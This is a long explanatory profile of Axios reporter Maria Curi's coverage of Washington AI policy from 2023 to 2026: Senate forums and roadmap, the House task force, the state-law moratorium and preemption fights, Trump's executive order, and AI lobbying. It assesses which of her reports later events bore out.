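# Maria Curi's Axios reporting on Washington AI policy

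## Who is Maria Curi, and what did she report about Congress's attempts to write AI law?

Maria Curi is a technology policy reporter at Axios, a US news company that publishes mostly short newsletters and web articles. She has covered artificial intelligence in Washington since 2023, reporting on bills in Congress, state laws, the lobbying around both, and how the White House and the Pentagon deal with the companies that build the most capable AI systems. She writes news, not opinion columns, so it is fair to judge her work by whether later events bore it out.

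Curi studied journalism at the University of Iowa, interned at Politico and then covered trade for Inside U.S. Trade, a subscription news service. She joined Bloomberg Law in 2021 to report on cybersecurity and telecommunications, according to *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy* (Roush, 2023), a notice on a site about business journalists. She also covered technology for Bloomberg Government, according to *Curi now covering tech for Bloomberg Government* (Roush). Axios hired her in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to write for a tech policy newsletter.

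That newsletter was Axios Pro Tech Policy, a paid product that Curi wrote with Ashley Gold. It included details mainly of interest to professionals, such as lists of the week's committee hearings with their starting times. In the last Axios Pro issue, on 28 August 2025, the company told subscribers that its policy reporters would move to the free newsletters, and that Gold and Curi would write about AI policy in the Friday editions of Axios AI+, its general newsletter on AI. On 12 September, Gold and Curi (2025) introduced the Friday edition as *AI+ Government*, a weekly on how lawmakers and regulators shape and use AI.

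The partnership ended when Gold left Axios in 2026, at some point between May and October and probably around the end of August. Her author page, Axios' *Ashley Gold*, still described her as co-author of AI+ Government when its newest story was dated 5 May. By 20 August the trade paper Deadline had reported that she was joining the news site Semafor as senior technology correspondent, according to a brief on the news digest WorldPing, *Semafor Taps Ashley Gold For Key Role Covering Technology*. The greeting in Axios' *AI+ Government* issue of 4 September 2026 mentions only Maria, and on 13 October Semafor published Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

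### How to read her stories

Axios articles open with a sentence or two of news, followed by short bullets under stock labels such as "Why it matters", "Driving the news" and "What's next". This format makes the facts easy to find, but a claim about why something happened often gets only one line. Reporters put their own judgment under the label "Our thought bubble", separate from what their sources told them.

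In the joint newsletters, "Maria reports" in an item's opening lines marks it as Curi's, and "Ashley writes" marks it as Gold's. Some items carry both names and some carry neither. These markers matter because the two divided big stories between them. Curi previewed the third and fourth of the Senate's AI forums in autumn 2023, while Gold previewed the second, in the Axios issue of 23 October 2023. The website drops the markers. When the two learned of a Senate committee's plans in May 2024, sources told "Maria and Ashley" in the Axios newsletter of 13 May 2024, but told "Axios" in the web version, Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

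Curi works from documents and unnamed sources. Axios' *AI+ Government* issue of 27 March 2026 reported what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his employees about a rival's negotiations with the Pentagon, citing internal Slack messages "seen by Maria". Such records can carry more weight than an unnamed staffer's account of the mood in the Senate, and her coverage contains both. Axios has a commercial tie to OpenAI, a company she covers. OpenAI stated in *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026) that it has funded the expansion of Axios Local, Axios' city newsletters, to places including Pittsburgh and Kansas City.

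### The Insight Forums and the committees

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, led Congress's first big push for AI law. He recruited two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich. In the autumn of 2023 the four held nine "AI Insight Forums", closed sessions in which executives, academics, union officials and advocates briefed senators. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai attended the first, on 13 September, which drew a crowd of reporters.

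In her lead story for Axios the next day, 14 September 2023, Curi turned to Congress's other work on AI. She counted four AI hearings that week and argued that, despite the excitement over the forum, committee leaders would have to work out the details and their staff would negotiate the language word by word.

The hearings partly supported her. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, Jon Ossoff asked witnesses how a law should define the AI systems it covers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed covering the most powerful models, the businesses that deploy AI in high-risk settings, and the data centers where models run. The Commerce Committee met at the same time, and senators who sat on both panels went back and forth. Maria Cantwell, who chaired Commerce, announced a bill there on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Two days later, the Senate's Homeland Security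 committee discussed the government's purchases of AI, and a House Oversight panel looked at how federal agencies use it. Because no single committee was responsible for AI, there was reason to follow the committees' work but also to doubt that they would produce anything quickly.

In the same article, Curi reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act with two colleagues. The bill would ban deceptive AI-made depictions of candidates in ads meant to influence federal elections. She wrote that the Senate was inclined to move faster on this issue than on others because the 2024 elections were near.

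By the end of October the forums had sped up from one a month to two in a day. Curi previewed the two 1 November sessions in Axios on 31 October 2023, a day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and quoted Schumer's reaction to the order: "You can't solve this problem without legislation." The first session was to cover work, and the second "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, finance and the courts. She named 31 speakers. The workforce session had five from labor and four from companies, while the high-impact session had one from labor and eight from companies.

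She also obtained in advance some of the arguments that participants planned to make to senators behind closed doors. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, planned to argue for shorter hours in place of layoffs and for a targeted job guarantee. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, thought major effects on employment were unlikely. He wanted policy to support AI that replaces workers as well as AI that assists them, because productivity growth depends on it. It is harder to know what the senators thought of these arguments.

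### The Senate roadmap

Schumer's group planned to turn the forums into a written roadmap for the committees. Rounds had told Gold it might appear as early as March 2024. In the Axios issue of 9 April 2024, Curi and Gold reported that May was more likely, and that people inside and outside the Capitol were unhappy. Senators complained that the forums were private and that they could not ask questions at them, and staff on the relevant committees had expected to see more of the roadmap. One source complained of "a little bit of bogarting of territory". Schumer's spokesperson replied that the forums and the roadmap would supplement the committees' work.

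All the critics were anonymous, and some worked for committees whose authority was at stake, so the story is better evidence of a dispute over jurisdiction than of a failed process. The two reporters went further in their "thought bubble", with an assessment that has held up. They wrote that Schumer wanted to repeat the CHIPS Act, the 2022 semiconductor law that had bipartisan support from the start, but that AI was more likely to split senators because it touches so many parts of life.

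Young told Gold, in the Axios issue of 9 May 2024, that little legislation would move before the roadmap came out. But Klobuchar's Rules Committee went ahead without it and planned a markup, where members amend and vote on bills, for three AI election bills on 15 May.

The roadmap came out that same day. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) described a 31-page report that drew on the nine forums and on private briefings. Schumer told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record, that it followed hundreds of meetings. It gave directions to committees and contained no bill, so after eight months of forums and drafting, the work was back where Curi had placed it the day after the first forum. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, quoted Schumer denying that this was a way to stall and promising that the Senate would not wait for one comprehensive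 law: "We're gonna bring them to the floor as they come out." He hoped that some bills would pass the Senate, and perhaps the House, by the end of the year.

Roll Call reported in *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) that technology companies mostly liked the roadmap for its light approach to regulation and its promise of funding, while civil society groups thought it said too little about harms and lacked specifics. Gold covered much of the reaction for Axios. In the 20 May 2024 issue, she had the first look at a "shadow report" in which advocacy groups called the roadmap a commitment to spend public money on innovation without explaining how this would protect anyone.

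The four senators wanted to raise federal spending on nondefense AI to $32 billion a year. In the Axios issue of 23 May 2024, Curi compared that goal with the budget talks, in which House Republicans proposed cutting the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by 6 percent. NIST writes technical standards and housed the government's new AI Safety Institute. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, testified that the previous year's cuts had forced a hiring freeze and led the agency to lose students and postdoctoral researchers. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, wanted $10.2 billion, $1.14 billion more than Congress had last given it, and its director described even that as "essentially just catching up". The mismatch between the spending goal and the budgets continued after the roadmap. This is the most solid of Curi's roadmap stories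 because it relied on public testimony and two sets of figures, with no unnamed sources.

A scoop from the same month proved less accurate. On 13 May she and Gold reported that the Senate Commerce Committee would mark up several AI bills on 22 May. The bills included the CREATE AI Act, which would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that provides researchers with computing power and data. Axios later added a reply from the committee's spokesperson, Tricia Enright: "we don't have anything scheduled yet." A week later, Gold and Curi's list of the week's hearings did not include the markup, and their 23 May issue reported votes that week in two House committees but none in Senate Commerce. The scoop had also said that a workforce bill might be ready for a vote. This looks like the AI education bill that Cantwell and Jerry Moran introduced only on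 23 May. The sources probably described a real plan that was then delayed.

### The House task force

In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a separate task force in February 2024, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. It had 24 members, half from each party, from 20 committees, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Drawing on so many committees was a sensible response to the complaint Curi and Gold had heard in the Senate, where those outside the leader's group of four felt shut out.

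Axios had the task force's report first and published *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024) on 17 December. The report has 253 pages, 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix (2024), *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. The task force favored small steps, rules that scale with risk, and human involvement in decisions with serious consequences for people. It advised Congress to monitor the risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, but not to place undue burdens on developers without clear evidence of danger. Hakeem Jeffries's office published Obernolte's description of the report as a roadmap for Congress in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

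The task force endorsed few specific bills, and a second article, Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), explained why. Members had disagreed over language, and naming bills became counterproductive. They also had little reason to finish anything weeks before Republicans took full control of Congress. Axios listed bills the task force had left out, including Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would make companies report on bias in their systems to the Federal Trade Commission, and Obernolte and Lieu's own bill on research prizes. "We think we've got some runway," Obernolte told reporters. The article opened with Republicans calling for more resources for the agencies, but Obernolte said he thought many of them already had what they needed.

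Johnson had not yet decided whether the task force would continue, and NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* also judged quick action unlikely. By then, the House and Senate had each spent most of a year on a guide that others would have to act on.

### What passed and what stalled

Seven months later, in the Axios issue of 31 July 2025, Gold and Curi listed the bills that were still pending. The list isn't marked as either reporter's own, so it belongs to both.

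One related bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had become law. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them. It deals with one clear harm that almost nobody defends. The NO FAKES Act, a broader bill against unauthorized replicas of people's voices and likenesses, had sponsors in both parties and both chambers. It had received a hearing but no markup.

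By July 2025 the CREATE AI Act had stalled, and only the House had reintroduced it. It had seemed easy to pass because it regulates nobody, industry liked the Commerce Committee package that included it, and the House task force had mentioned it by name. Gold and Curi thought President Trump's AI action plan, which backed the research program, might win over Republicans, but they doubted that the government could run the program well after deep cuts to the National Science Foundation. Curi had written about a milder form of this problem in May 2024.

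Klobuchar's election bill is the better test of Curi's early emphasis on committees. It had sponsors from both parties and an obvious deadline, and it cleared the Rules Committee in 2024. It never reached the Senate floor, although Schumer had promised to bring bills there as they came out of committee. When the sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, Gold and Curi doubted that it would get a vote, because Washington now favored acceleration over caution. They were right, and Axios' *AI+ Government* issue of 7 August 2026 led with a report that voters' protection against AI deepfakes before the midterms depended on a patchwork of state rules.

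Curi was right that committees would draft the AI bills. They wrote and approved bills while the leadership's roadmap was late, and the roadmap then left the remaining work to them. Floor time, money and majority support were harder to get than drafts, and party leaders control much of that. Her September 2023 article didn't promise that committee work would become law, so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. But a reader who used it to judge where AI law would succeed or fail would have focused on drafting instead of the stage after it.

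Axios wrote in the lead story of its *AI+ Government* issue of 19 September 2025 that Democrats "did little to put guardrails on AI when they had control of Congress." This simplifies a little, because Democrats controlled only the Senate during the forums and the roadmap, while Republicans held the House. Republican control of both chambers did not settle the matter quickly either. Children's online safety bills were among those still waiting in July 2025, partly because two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had fallen out over the moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In March 2026, a week after the White House sent Congress its own framework for AI law, Axios reported new momentum in Washington but no agreed way to turn it into legislation.

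### Sanders's AI "tax"

By mid-2026 some proposals had become far more ambitious than anything in the roadmap. On 18 June, Axios published *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), which Curi's author page lists among her stories. Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wanted a one-time tax on every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Each company would pay by giving half of its equity to a new national investment fund under seven commissioners. The fund would pay Americans an annual dividend of 5 percent. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest, and the government would take shares only in the AI part.

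Most of the article is about whether this could work. The bill covers data centers, computing infrastructure and robotics as well as model developers, so it would reach Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Axios wrote that the government would get half of "everything" from such firms. That is an overstatement if the split between AI and non-AI business holds, but Axios also doubted that a large technology company could separate the two. Existing shareholders, including pension funds, might bear the cost. A large gap in the bill is that it bars the fund from selling its shares but doesn't specify where the dividend would come from. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday. Five percent of that is about $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each American.

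Even so, the article advised readers not to dismiss the plan, because Trump's officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies on a smaller scale. The bill still had no number four days later, when Mollenkamp (2026) described its text in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Around the same time, Sanders complained on NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Congress had not passed "one significant piece of legislation" on AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is an exception only if a law on intimate images counts as AI law. In September, Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Neither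 proposal has become law.

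## What did she report about the fight over state AI laws?

States acted on AI much faster than Congress. Axios reported on 27 May 2025 that 26 states had enacted more than 75 AI measures that year, on subjects from deepfakes to whistleblowers, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Curi has since covered several attempts at preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

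AI companies object to following different rules in each state, which Altman told Congress was onerous. Supporters of a ban on state rules also said the ban would give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

Opponents expected Congress to do nothing with that time. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and a former congressman, made this case to Gold in the Axios issue of 23 June 2025. He sympathized with the argument that a patchwork of laws is harder on small companies, but thought the alternative was "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing". He said that while he was in the House, its majority leaders sent word that they would block every AI bill. Congress's record supports him. A federal standard that took effect at the same time as preemption would address much of his objection,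 but the first proposal did not include one.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

In May 2025, the House passed the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill.

The bill moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Republicans could therefore pass the moratorium without any Democrats. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state regulation is not obviously a budget matter. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply with the rule.

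Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by making federal broadband grants depend on whether a state was regulating AI, which gave the ban an effect on the budget. The grants came from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for expanding internet access, to which the bill added $500 million for AI. The condition also gave senators a new reason to oppose the ban, because their states wanted the grants.

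The 27 May issue cited a Republican staffer who thought the provision had a solid chance in the Senate. Few senators had come out against it, and they had bigger priorities, such as savings from Medicaid. The staffer also thought it might survive the Byrd Rule, and that prediction proved better than the one about its chances in the Senate. The issue also named two Republicans with reservations, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and Blackburn turned out to matter most.

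### The "temporary pause"

Curi's main scoop on the moratorium came on 23 June 2025. She had seen the bill text that the parliamentarian had approved, which now called the ban a "temporary pause" but kept its length at ten years.

The new version set aside $25 million for agreements on AI infrastructure, which mattered more than the new name in the headline. Sources told Axios that the money helped the section get past the parliamentarian. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills cost, had now scored parts of the section as having a small effect on the budget.

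The story also described a dispute over how much money a state could lose. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the text would let the Trump administration rescind BEAD grants and restart them only if states agreed to the pause. On that reading, the whole $42 billion was at risk, not only the new $500 million. Democratic staff on the Commerce Committee agreed, and noted that a former Cruz aide, Arielle Roth, would run the program once the Senate confirmed her. One of them warned that the text covered "automated decision systems", so the ban would reach more laws than it seemed to.

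Cruz's office did not respond to Curi's request for comment, so her story included only opponents' interpretations of the text. The $42 billion figure was their view of what the text would allow, and nobody had shown that the administration planned to use it that way. The parliamentarian's approval wasn't final. Four days later, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that she was reviewing whether the larger sum was at stake. It added that an AI law Greg Abbott had just signed would probably jeopardize the share going to Texas, Cruz's own state.

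### Compromise and collapse

Axios covered the next week closely in web stories, without specifying which reporter learned what. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which guards musicians' voices against AI imitation, without working against Trump's bill. On 26 June, Axios reported that she had privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would exempt existing state AI laws, civil torts and laws on children's online safety.

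On Sunday, 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to a five-year pause on state AI laws, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, Axios reported the next day. The R Street Institute welcomed the deal as a major compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. But states would have to prove that the exempt laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios. Tennessee might therefore have had to defend the laws Blackburn had negotiated to protect.

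The dispute over the grants also continued. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in a statement published by the committee that the commerce secretary could still force states to take the deal or lose all their BEAD funding.

After a day of objections from advocacy groups and others, Blackburn withdrew. She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed national ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy framework. She then joined Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in an amendment to remove the provision. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the pause, and Cruz voted with the majority, Axios reported.

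The 99–1 vote exaggerates how strongly the Senate opposed preemption, though opponents have cited it ever since. The amendment to remove the provision needed only four Republicans if every Democrat backed it. Once it was clear that the provision would lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Andrews, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the revised five-year version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. The Senate never voted on that version, which would have been a better test.

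Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's retreat had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA. That is one lobbyist's opinion, but KOSA still had not become law a year later, when the White House tried to use it to win Blackburn's support for preemption.

### What the states had passed

In the final Axios Pro issue, on 28 August 2025, Gold and Curi picked three state laws to watch. Colorado's AI Act would require developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. California's AI Transparency Act would apply to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and help people identify AI-made content. Tennessee's ELVIS Act was already in effect.

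Colorado lawmakers had just delayed their act from February to 30 June 2026 and dropped an attempt to strengthen it. The newsletter called this a clear example of tech lobbying holding back a state's plans. (In May, Axios had written that Colorado passed the act in February 2025. The state passed it in 2024, and February 2026 was when it was due to take effect.)

None of the three laws was mainly about catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against such harm. In 2025, he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Gold and Curi explained in their newsletter of 5 December 2025 that SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and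 report safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and expands access to cloud computing for smaller developers and researchers.

New York's RAISE Act, from state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, also called for safety plans and incident reports. A week later, Gold and Curi, citing unnamed people who had reviewed the document, reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had crossed out the original text and replaced it with text that matched SB 53 almost word for word. The bill became law by the end of the year, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) ranked it with California's law as the country's strictest on AI developers' safety.

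This was a good scoop, and it matters more to the preemption debate than the newsletter pointed out. If New York copies California, a developer that complies with one law has done much of the work needed to comply with the other. Axios had also reported in May that several states were using Colorado's act as a model. Copying doesn't remove the patchwork, because states can amend and enforce similar laws differently, and laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring still vary. But it weakens the case for preempting state laws on the most capable models.

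### The defense bill and the executive order

Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* reported that advocates expected separate bills to preempt state laws after the moratorium failed. On 21 November 2025, Gold and Curi reported, citing two Republican aides, that House Republican leaders instead wanted to put preemption in another must-pass bill, the annual defense policy bill. Several versions of the preemption proposal were circulating, including one that mirrored California's new law.

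The two reporters called the effort a long shot. The leaders of both Armed Services committees were wary, Democrats were unlikely to help, and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida were opposed. Two weeks later, the final defense bill left out preemption. The 5 December newsletter, citing three sources, reported that Trump might now turn to an executive order. Axios had seen a draft of the order in November, and he signed it on 11 December.

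Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) noted of the draft order that a president can't cancel state laws, but that the White House could still direct agencies, encourage lawsuits and pressure lawmakers. The signed order relied on these indirect means. It gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, for instance on the ground that their laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also required the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with the order, including any that made AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or forced disclosures that violated the Constitution. This last category could threaten SB 53, which is largely about disclosure.

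The commerce secretary also had to set conditions for states to receive remaining BEAD money. This revived the link to broadband grants that had hurt Cruz's proposal in June, but did not require a vote in Congress. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quotes Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, as saying that state regulation "could cripple the industry". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who opposes preemption, told Gold that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had misled the president.

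On 24 April 2026 Gold and Curi reported that agencies had missed three deadlines set by the order, all on 11 March. The Commerce Department had published neither its review of state laws nor its broadband conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not explained when consumer protection law might override state rules. An FTC spokesman promised a statement "very soon". The reporters called the goal of knocking down state laws "distant" and described the White House's calls to state legislators as a substitute for federal policy. Those calls had already helped sink a bill in Utah.

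On 1 July, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

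By then Colorado had replaced its act. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued, but Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before any court ruled. The new law mainly requires giving people notice, and EPIC said the law dropped important safety and testing requirements. The federal lawsuit may have added pressure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Colorado was already retreating in August 2025, before Trump's order. Gold and Curi's August account of Colorado therefore holds up well. A March 2026 forecast in their newsletter, that the administration would go after California's and New York's safety laws first, was less accurate, though the newsletter noted that Colorado's was the only law the order named.

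### The March plan and the June package

On 20 March 2026 the White House did publish one document the order called for, a four-page framework. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave disputes over AI training and copyright to the courts. The framework also covered children's safety, AI replicas of people, and energy costs, and proposed "regulatory sandboxes" where developers could experiment under looser rules.

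Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) judged that the White House was stating a position more than advancing a bill. It said Republicans would struggle to fit everything into one bill that could win Democratic votes. Axios lists the article under Mackenzie Weinger, who edited the policy newsletter, so Curi may not have written it, but she and Gold repeated the judgment in April. The day the article was published, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

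On 8 June 2026, Curi and Gold were the first to report that the White House was negotiating a trade in which Congress would override some state AI laws and the White House would support bills on child safety and deepfakes. Axios (2026) credited both reporters in its morning newsletter the next day. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, was the lead negotiator. Her spokesperson said on the record that the package would include the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, and would not be "blanket pre-emption".

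The trade made sense for her because she had said in 2025 that states must remain free to act until Congress passed national protections, and the package would include several of them. Axios added that the package would be hard to finish with the August recess approaching in an election year.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, credited Axios with the story and noted that the Senate's KOSA includes a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from their design, while the House favored parental controls. Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, reported on 17 June that Blackburn would soon introduce her bill, which would also contain the App Store Accountability Act. DeSantis said preemption without broader federal rules would be an "amnesty for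 Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

The package then stalled. Duball (2026) reported in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Trump met Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office on 20 July without giving a final endorsement. Cruz was reportedly considering a committee vote on AI bills on 29 July but had not scheduled one. Only 33 days remained that year when both chambers planned to be in session.

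In late September, Axios' last *AI+ Government* issue reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House aide who had pushed for preemption in Congress, was leaving. It also noted a letter from 23 state attorneys general asking for comprehensive federal AI rules. By 29 November, Congress had not passed a preemption law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected Democrats to control both chambers from January.

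The June scoop's account of the negotiations and its warning about the calendar have held up, but its treatment of the rival House proposal needs more qualification. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft that month that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Gold and Curi wrote that the draft wasn't the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. Congress has passed nothing that contradicts them, but by late November Broadband Breakfast was describing Obernolte and Trahan's bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, as the leading one for the next Congress.

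That bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are central to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it were more protective than the federal one. This would address Jackson's fear that Congress would replace state protections with nothing. But companies would still face different rules in states with more protective laws, and someone would have to decide which laws qualify.

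## What did she report about AI companies' lobbying and the groups that oppose them?

When the Senate removed the moratorium from Trump's budget bill on 1 July 2025, Axios gave much of the credit to outside groups. Governors, state legislators, conservative pundits, faith groups, labor unions and attorneys general from red and blue states had asked Congress to take it out, along with more than 100 groups that advocate for consumers and children.

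These opponents wanted different things. A week before the vote, in Gold and Curi's newsletter, Axios (2025) described the campaign's right wing, which included Steve Bannon, the House Freedom Caucus and Mike Davis, who founded a conservative advocacy group called the Article III Project. Davis said on Bannon's show that the moratorium gave big technology companies "the green light to censor conservatives". He was worried about losing laws in states such as Florida and Texas, which right-wing groups supported because they believe they have been silenced online. Democrats wanted to keep state consumer protections. Both sides agreed that states should stay free to pass laws, which was enough to defeat a federal ban, but to write a federal law they would also have to agree on what it should say.

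The administration wasn't united either. David Sacks strongly supported the pause and said it would help prevent "AI Doomerism". Vice President JD Vance said he could "go both ways" because he disliked California's regulations but wanted to protect Nashville's musicians.

Axios credited two arguments in particular. One was that states with AI laws could lose all their federal broadband grants, a warning that also brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. The other was that Marsha Blackburn's compromise with Ted Cruz had a loophole, and that Tennessee would lose its AI protections for children and artists.

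There is better evidence that the second argument had an effect, because Blackburn abandoned the compromise after a day of such objections. It is harder to tell how many votes the broadband warning changed, since most senators voted after the provision had lost.

Industry groups responded with arguments about competition. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-backed American Edge Project, told Axios that without a national approach "American innovation will be buried under a patchwork of red tape", and that China would benefit. Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said startups now faced a "chaotic patchwork of state laws". Neither man's quoted remarks addressed the complaints about broadband money or children's protections.

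### The Utah dispute

Advocates had less success in Utah in early 2026, when they were trying to pass a law instead of blocking one. The White House sent a memo attacking a state AI bill in the middle of the legislative session. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, told Gold that the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Gold and Curi reported on 6 March that safety advocates had responded with billboards targeting Sacks. Gold did the interviews for that story.

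Fifty Republican state lawmakers also wrote to Trump that week, objecting to officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to drop AI bills. The White House did not directly respond to questions about the letter.

McKay had an interest in blaming the White House, but the same newsletter includes an example from Florida that doesn't rely on an advocate's account. Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights had passed the state Senate, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, said he would not take it up. Perez told reporters that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

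### Safety groups as sources and as subjects

Some of Curi's stories about advocacy groups examine their finances, while others mainly quote them. In June 2025, for example, she quoted Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) on what the moratorium's text would do to broadband grants. From this, readers learned how ARI interpreted the bill, but not who funded the group or which senators it met.

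ARI launched in March 2024, arguing that Congress could adapt rules from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy for AI, according to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024). Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) later reported that ARI was hiring staff to work on AI policy in all 50 states.

On 14 September 2026, Curi broke the news that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, was about to hold a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Jacob Coxon. Coxon is a researcher who had quit Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over safety fears. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) also listed union leaders, actors, clergy and Blackburn as speakers. The story has no figures on the institute's funding or spending.

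Its most useful interview was with Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. Blackburn had led the talks on trading children's safety laws for preemption. Garcia, who was due to speak at the same event, rejected that kind of trade, saying "we don't trade lives". So the supporters of children's safety laws whom the White House hoped to win over were divided about the deal. Curi concluded that it was "far from settled" whether such alliances would produce policy.

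### Lobbying and access

AI companies' direct lobbying is growing from a small base. In January 2026, Gold and Curi reported that Anthropic had hired three more outside lobbying firms since December, including one that mostly represents health care clients. OpenAI had worked with DLA Piper and Akin Gump, two large Washington law firms. Both companies still spent far less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

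Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) reported that AI lobbying spending reached a record $130 million in 2025 and that OpenAI and Anthropic each set new highs in the first quarter of 2026. The January newsletter suggested that super PACs and gifts to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom might achieve more than lobbying, because the White House was making most AI policy. That was plausible in January, but the June negotiations over preemption showed that the White House still needed Congress.

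Trade groups lobby too. TechNet, which represents technology executives, gave Gold its 2026 priorities in advance. The first was to avoid a jumble of state AI laws or a federal law that would burden smaller companies.

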